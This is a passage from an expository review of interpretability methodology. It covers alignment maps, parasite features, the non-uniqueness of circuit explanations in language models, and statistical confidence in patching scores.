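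By the theorem, a suitable map exists, but a researcher might still be unable to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. Larger maps could represent more complicated alignments.

They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiments on a small trained network. With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the network no longer represented the two equalities separately by that layer. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

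The second task was name copying. The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

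These networks break the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Its conclusion also can't fully hold for them. If the base and source are the same prompt, a reversible map gives back exactly the original state, and the model's answer is as wrong as before. A perfect score must therefore come from pairs of different prompts, where the map can send the mixed state anywhere. In an untrained model, the ability to name the right person presumably comes only from the map.

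Sutter and colleagues repeated the analysis on the largest model at different stages of training. The model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

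The search failed for one equality-task algorithm, which stores the first input in a variable. Its IIA stayed around 50% even with non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the network's activations seem to contain the first input.

### Parasite features

Linear maps ruled out the false "and" algorithm above, but they can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a layer, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. A patch can then make the property appear to control the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

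Their main example is an absurd grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one: "The man next to the counter is", but "The woman next to the counter are". Suppose a language model handles English verbs normally, and we add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The new neuron can't affect anything, so the model behaves exactly as before.

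Now suppose that this neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that another activation is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones. The model prefers a plural verb when the second activation is above 0. "Man" then gives the state (−1, −1), and "woman" gives (1, −1). An alignment map can describe these states with two new coordinates:

- gender
- number − 2 × gender

For "man", the new coordinates are −1 and 1. Patching in the gender of "woman" changes the first to 1 and leaves the second at 1. Converting back gives a gender of 1 and a number of 1 + 2 = 3, so the model now prefers "are". The patch copied only gender, but number also changed because the map held "number minus twice gender" fixed instead of number. The effect of setting one quantity depends on what the researcher keeps constant, as it does with variables tied together by definition.

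This resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, which also combines a direction that carries a signal with one that affects the output. But the steering direction here is active in ordinary runs, since the model uses it for every verb. A patched state may therefore look like one that often occurs on other prompts, though not on this one.

A rotation can do this only to a limited extent. In the example, a patch along the direction halfway between gender and number moves "man" to (0, 0), exactly on the boundary between "is" and "are". No other single direction would move the number activation further, because a rotated patch can transfer at most half of the gender gap to it. A general linear map can amplify the gap as much as necessary.

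### When a parasite can exist

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can find a parasite feature if there is a steering direction and a direction that separates the inputs cleanly enough. The separation must be clean because the map amplifies every difference along the separating direction. The map has to carry states across the steering threshold when the base and source belong to different classes, but not when they belong to the same class.

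For example, suppose that ordinary states lie within 1 of zero along the steering direction, and that the output is sure to take one value above 3 and the other below −3. Suppose also that the two classes of input are at least 4 apart, with a spread of at most 0.5 within each. The map must amplify the difference by a factor of more than (1 + 3)/4 = 1 to push any state across, and by less than (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4 to keep patches within a class harmless. Any factor between 1 and 4 meets both conditions. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

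Beyond its three assumptions, the theorem also requires that the network already give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs. The network doesn't meet this condition for the gender rule. Patching "woman" with "woman" changes nothing, so the model still ranks "is" above "are", while the correct answer under the rule is "are". A parasite for this rule can reproduce the predicted effect of changing the gender, but it can't match the algorithm on every pair, and a check on unpatched prompts would expose it. Parasites are more dangerous when the network does solve the task, because this check can't detect them.

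### Agreement and addition

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer, then applies an arbitrary reversible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map let the subject's gender shift the model's preference between singular and plural verbs on sentences outside the training set. Plain rotations had a weaker effect.

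The second task was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that gets over 99% of such sums right. The MIB benchmark had proposed an algorithm with a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Patching the carry variable from the second sum into the first should therefore change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the more flexible maps produced the predicted answers with high accuracy.

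A researcher could easily take this for a discovery about how Llama adds. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it:

- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition would subtract 7 because there was nothing to carry.
- Sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction in the two-coordinate plane, while the direction that changed the answer was at right angles to it. For a genuine feature, ordinary subject–verb agreement, the two directions could line up, and prompts with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
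- Removing both coordinates from the layer lowered the accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%.

The first reason seems the strongest. The third is weaker, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, because later components might compensate for the loss. These results also don't show that Llama has no carry variable. Llama could represent one non-linearly, and the search could have found a parasite instead.

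### Limiting the map

One reply to these results is to restrict the alignment map in advance. If a researcher has good reason to think that a network stores a variable along a straight direction, a linear map is the right choice and the 2025 theorem does not apply. Linear maps can fail, as with the "and" algorithm, so finding one that succeeds gives some information about the network.

The restriction to linear maps is hard to justify. Some features don't seem to lie along straight directions. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix, and a linear map could miss such a variable or find only part of it. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same problem arose with probes, where a complex classifier may learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Researchers proposed several ways to trade accuracy against complexity but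 never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because linear maps tracked the model's progress in their results, but they say they can't justify this formally.

With a limited map, results can therefore still support claims about how easily a variable can be controlled. The hierarchical equality results support the claim that linear patches control the two equalities better in the earlier layers than in the third, but not that the third layer has lost the information. They also don't establish that the network uses the patched direction, because linear maps can combine unrelated directions, as parasite features show.

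### Testing on new inputs

The map in the proof of the 2025 theorem is an extreme form of overfitting, because constructing it requires knowing in advance where every mixture of states should go. It is not guaranteed to work on inputs that nobody considered when constructing it. In practice, Sutter and colleagues found that IIA was low when they tested the name-copying maps on names that had not appeared in training.

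The choice of new inputs matters, because the same kind of map had scored nearly 100% on new test examples when the names were familiar. A random split of the data may therefore miss the problem, so a researcher should hold out whole categories, such as names, topics or sentence patterns. A map that passes this kind of test is more than a list of memorised answers, and the researcher can reasonably expect it to work on similar inputs.

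But parasites can pass it too. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", followed by a question about the sentiment. They trained a map to make the sentiment depend on whether the noun concerned food or entertainment, regardless of the adjectives. Even though all the nouns and adjectives in the test were new, patching in the other kind of noun made the target sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to its opposite. Both directions exist in the model, so joining them works as well on new words as on old ones.

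Testing on new inputs therefore supports the claim that a patch controls the output, but not the claim that the network normally controls its output in the same way. A better check for parasites is to run the same search for algorithms that the network almost certainly doesn't follow, as with the sums that change by 7. If those searches succeed as often as the search for the plausible algorithm, success with the plausible algorithm is weak evidence that the network follows it. Running the search on untrained networks provides a similar check on non-linear maps.

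### Abstraction as computational explanation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that any ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind, if we may choose freely which physical states stand for which computational ones. The usual response was that only some ways of matching states count, and that a system has to behave correctly under interventions as well as on its actual path. The 2025 theorem shows that requiring correct behavior under interventions is not enough if the choice of map remains free.

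Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard defend the approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They use causal abstraction to explain what it means for a system to carry out a computation. They argue that this question is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 post by Christopher Potts, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, as part of a growing emphasis on robust results that generalise.

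This defence is persuasive about the definition. The claim "the network computes whether the first pair matches" needs a precise meaning, and agreement under interventions is a good candidate for part of it. Sutter and colleagues also regard such agreement as necessary but not sufficient. If the map is fixed on independent grounds, a single mismatch refutes an exact claim, as the third pair did for unit A in the two-copy network.

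The defence doesn't specify which maps to allow, and a high IIA can't show that a map should be allowed if gradient descent chose that map to maximise IIA. The addition experiment supports the claim that patching two coordinates can change Llama's answer by 10. To claim that Llama itself adds by using a carry variable at those coordinates, a researcher would also need evidence that the computation follows the same path from input to answer when nothing is patched.

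## How many explanations pass the same tests

Researchers can measure an effect exactly and still not know which explanation it supports. In the two-copy network, the average effect of A on the output is 1/2 in every repetition of the experiment, but this doesn't establish that A is the part that does the copying, because B does the same thing.

Statisticians distinguish estimation, which is about getting a quantity right, from identification, which is about whether the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this distinction to mediation analysis. The effect of patching a given head is identifiable because the researcher has specified both the model and the intervention. But the claim that the mechanism is in that head is usually not identifiable, because other parts of the network may be able to produce the same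 behaviour.

### Four circuits for the two-copy network

The paper uses the two-copy network to demonstrate the problem. A circuit can contain either internal unit, both or neither, and to run it we set every unit outside it to 0. The table shows how often each circuit's output differs from the whole network's, first on ordinary runs and then when a researcher also sets one unit. Setting a unit outside the circuit has no effect on the circuit, because that unit stays at 0.

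| Circuit | Ordinary runs | do(A = 0) | do(A = 1) | do(B = 0) | do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary runs, three circuits have perfect circuit faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. No other criterion that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged. Only the circuit with both units still passes when the tests include interventions on single units. Under do(B = 1), for example, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit with A alone still outputs 0 when X = 0.

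More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation e as a device for answering questions about the network, and scores it by its expected error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest expected error. When some candidate is perfect, adding questions can only eliminate candidates that tie with it.

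More tests do not always narrow the candidates to one explanation. For example, the idle unit C never affects the output, so the circuits {A, B} and {A, B, C} both pass every test. Here a preference for smaller circuits does help, because it removes C. We therefore need more interventions to handle redundant causes, and limits on the candidate circuits to exclude superfluous parts. Choosing the right interventions is easy in this example because we already know how the network works. Finding interventions that distinguish competing explanations in a large network is an unsolved problem.

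### Counting explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the tests in trained networks small enough to check nearly everything. Their main example network computes the exclusive-or of two bits and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that got every answer right. It then tested interpretations of each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". An interpretation passed if the gate's output matched the neuron's activation whenever the gate's inputs matched the activations of the preceding neurons.

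The algorithm-first search began with a formula for exclusive-or, which can be written in many ways, such as "P or Q, but not both" and "P without Q, or Q without P". For each formula, the search looked for groups of neurons that could represent the formula's intermediate steps, and kept the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas on this network. Both passed, with a combined 159 perfect mappings.

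As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. These figures are undercounts because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had at least 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

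The circuit counts are the less surprising result. The circuit-first search tests only ordinary inputs, which could not separate A from B even in the two-copy network, and many of the circuits may differ only in an unnecessary connection. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence because each passed every interchange intervention. Preferring the sparsest explanation also did not narrow the candidates to one.

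### Disjoint sets of neurons

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions. In one, the answer is "Scar", but the model first has to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their values with those from a prompt that asks only for the first step. This often changed the model's answer to the first step's answer, such as "Simba", while patching 12 random neurons never did.

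Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. Patching the full group made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to produce this effect. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high after seeing some of the results.

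A second experiment shows how one accurate measurement can fit two very different explanations. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a smaller Qwen model reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. The effect carried over to new questions, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons could carry information about capitals, or they could supply a constant that the model needs whatever the country. The second explanation seems right, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

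### Different circuits, same computation?

Circuits that look different may work in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model should output "D" after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with a natural mixture. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a fresh sample of words for each circuit, for a total of 75 circuits.

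The algorithm starts with the whole network and removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. In the largest model, the resulting circuits for different word-frequency bands shared an average of 37% of all the connections in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have this overlap if they shared about 54. But circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation had little to do with word frequency.

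The researchers then tested whether connections found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They began with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the extra connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are samples from a set of equivalent descriptions of one mechanism.

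Small transformers were trained to check that the method could detect different mechanisms. Depending on the first token, they had to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablation tests confirmed that the two rules used different components, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control makes the main result considerably more convincing. In a replication on subject–verb agreement, band-specific connections also helped other bands almost as much as their own.

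Other evidence in the study is weaker. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The circuits are not fully interchangeable, although the researchers attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They also patched the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and the output almost always followed the source prompt. The patch worked best in late layers, where it carries over nearly everything that determines the next token, so the model should repeat the source run's answer.

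Circuits within one task can also differ in what they do. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task sometimes reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on other variants, which suggests that the model uses more than one mechanism. How much circuits vary also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in five models, circuits made of whole components were similar across examples but also across tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

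### Changing the analyst's settings

The main analysis in the copying study used one discovery method, with one threshold per model for removing connections. A second method and nearby thresholds led to the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied many more settings at once to examine whether two competent analysts would report the same thing. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale applied published methods to GPT-2 small's name-copying task, varying seven choices, including the type of ablation, the output measure and the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

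A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mostly in late layers. The chance that two randomly chosen analysts disagree is approximately 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For all nine statements, this is

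1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + …) ≈ 0.73

so analysts with different settings would disagree 73% of the time. The median pair of circuits had an overlap of only 4%.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, disagreement falls to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. The discovery methods therefore find something real, but an analyst's settings still affect where in the network the behaviour appears to be. Mahale studied only one model and one task.

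### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale also disputes that rival circuits are functionally equivalent. Two circuits in this study were either both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, hardly more than expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

Part of the disagreement is about what "interchangeable" means. If two circuits are each right on 90% of examples and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78–93% in the four larger models, where the circuits' average accuracies were 88–96%. Unrelated errors would produce agreement of about 79–92%, so although the circuits succeed equally often, these figures don't show that they fail on the same examples. By Mahale's stricter standard, they might not count as interchangeable either.

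The circuits in the two studies also differ in quality. In all but the smallest model, every circuit in the copying study kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In Mahale's study, average accuracy varied with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the circuits had only 10 connections. An accuracy of 51% is close to chance for a choice between two names, and circuits performing at chance will disagree. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the accurate circuits, so poor quality doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

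The results are compatible if circuits that perform well share a common core but contain different errors outside it. Researchers could test this by varying the analyst's settings, keeping only the circuits that pass a strict accuracy threshold, and running the transfer tests from the copying study on them.

### Averages over prompts and interventions

Researchers need statistics even though each run of a network is exact, because most published scores are averages over many prompts and interventions, and they can test only a sample of them.

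For example, aligning the one-copy algorithm with unit A gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 75%, because patching fails when the base input is 1 and the source input is 0. A researcher who tested five random pairs would still see a perfect score about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

The score also depends on how the researcher chooses the pairs. If the source input equals the base input 90% of the time, the failing pair makes up only 5% of the tests and the accuracy rises to 95%, although the network and the hypothesis are the same.

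Asiaee therefore proposes that researchers define the quantity they are estimating before they report a score. In Certified Interventional Fidelity, this quantity is

θ = average of S(X, I), with X drawn from 𝒟 and I drawn from Π

where 𝒟 is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and S is a score between 0 and 1. S might be 1 when the network and an algorithm disagree, for example, or the share of a behaviour that a patch restores.

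### A confidence interval for a patching score

If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and samples them independently, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that a network matches an algorithm on 920 of 1,000 tests, and we want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The margin is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, which gives an interval from 87.7% to 96.3%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 tests.

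This formula doesn't apply if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. For that case, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version uses a smaller δ at each step, and its margin after 1,000 tests is 0.095, more than twice as wide as the formula's. A more efficient version accounts for how much the scores vary, and it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in most of Asiaee's comparisons.

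Testing many components and reporting the best one also requires a wider interval. For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, a standard correction divides δ by 144, which increases the fixed-sample margin above from 0.043 to 0.066. In the famous "dead salmon" study from 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis without such a correction found brain regions that seemed to respond.

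Another check is to repeat the analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

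### Results that depend on the interventions

Asiaee's experiments show how much the choice of Π can matter. In one set, Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits, reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256, and compared the original and reduced networks under matching interventions. Each intervention replaced the values of some of the remaining units with their values on another image, choosing each unit with probability p.

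| How the layer was reduced | Agreement at p = 0.1 | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Replacing units with learned linear combinations | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

A claim that the smaller network preserves the original's causal behaviour would be well supported for mild interventions but wrong for severe ones. Three output measures gave statistically indistinguishable results with up to 20% of the units swapped, but two of them clearly differed at 50%.

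Asiaee also evaluated five name-copying circuits in GPT-2 small, with between 3 and 13 heads. Patching each circuit's clean values into corrupted runs restored 96–97% of the original behaviour on average, and 2,000 tests were enough to certify an average of at least 95% for each circuit. The estimates are precise, but they don't identify a unique circuit, and Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation and not identification.

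### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state what their conclusions depend on, as economists usually do. A paper that makes a causal claim should:

1. Make clear in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a separate section.
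4. Test each core assumption, or say what evidence would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

For the name-copying circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant one, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour of interest.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers to show that such disclosure is rare. None had a separate section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation score, such as circuit faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required, and three did so in part. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them.

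Lin and Liu then had two coders classify 30 papers using only the title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu describe the absence of a dedicated section in all 30 as their most robust finding, but an abstract can't show whether the body of a paper contains such a section. Either 19 or 26 papers relied on a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (kappa = 0.26).

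The audit therefore provides little evidence of how common the problem is. But the proposal doesn't depend on the audit, because readers need to know what the researcher assumed about other pathways to judge whether a patching result supports a mechanism. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. Requiring a test for each assumption would help, as would Asiaee's simpler request that papers specify the distributions of inputs and interventions and report an interval.

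### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some philosophers and researchers would not be troubled by this. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a system, and several explanations can do that. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

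This is a good reply when the rival explanations give the same answer to every question the user cares about. Someone who only wants to predict the two-copy network's ordinary outputs can use the circuit with A alone or the one with B alone. But the choice matters to an engineer who wants to delete a unit or predict what happens when one fails. An explanation can therefore be useful without being unique, but its users need to know which questions it has been tested on.

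A realist thinks that a network runs one particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that evidence can reveal that algorithm only if it rules out the others. When it doesn't, researchers can report all the explanations that passed, or make a less detailed claim that is true under all of them. For example, they can correctly say that A and B together carry the input to the output in the two-copy network, without choosing between A and B.
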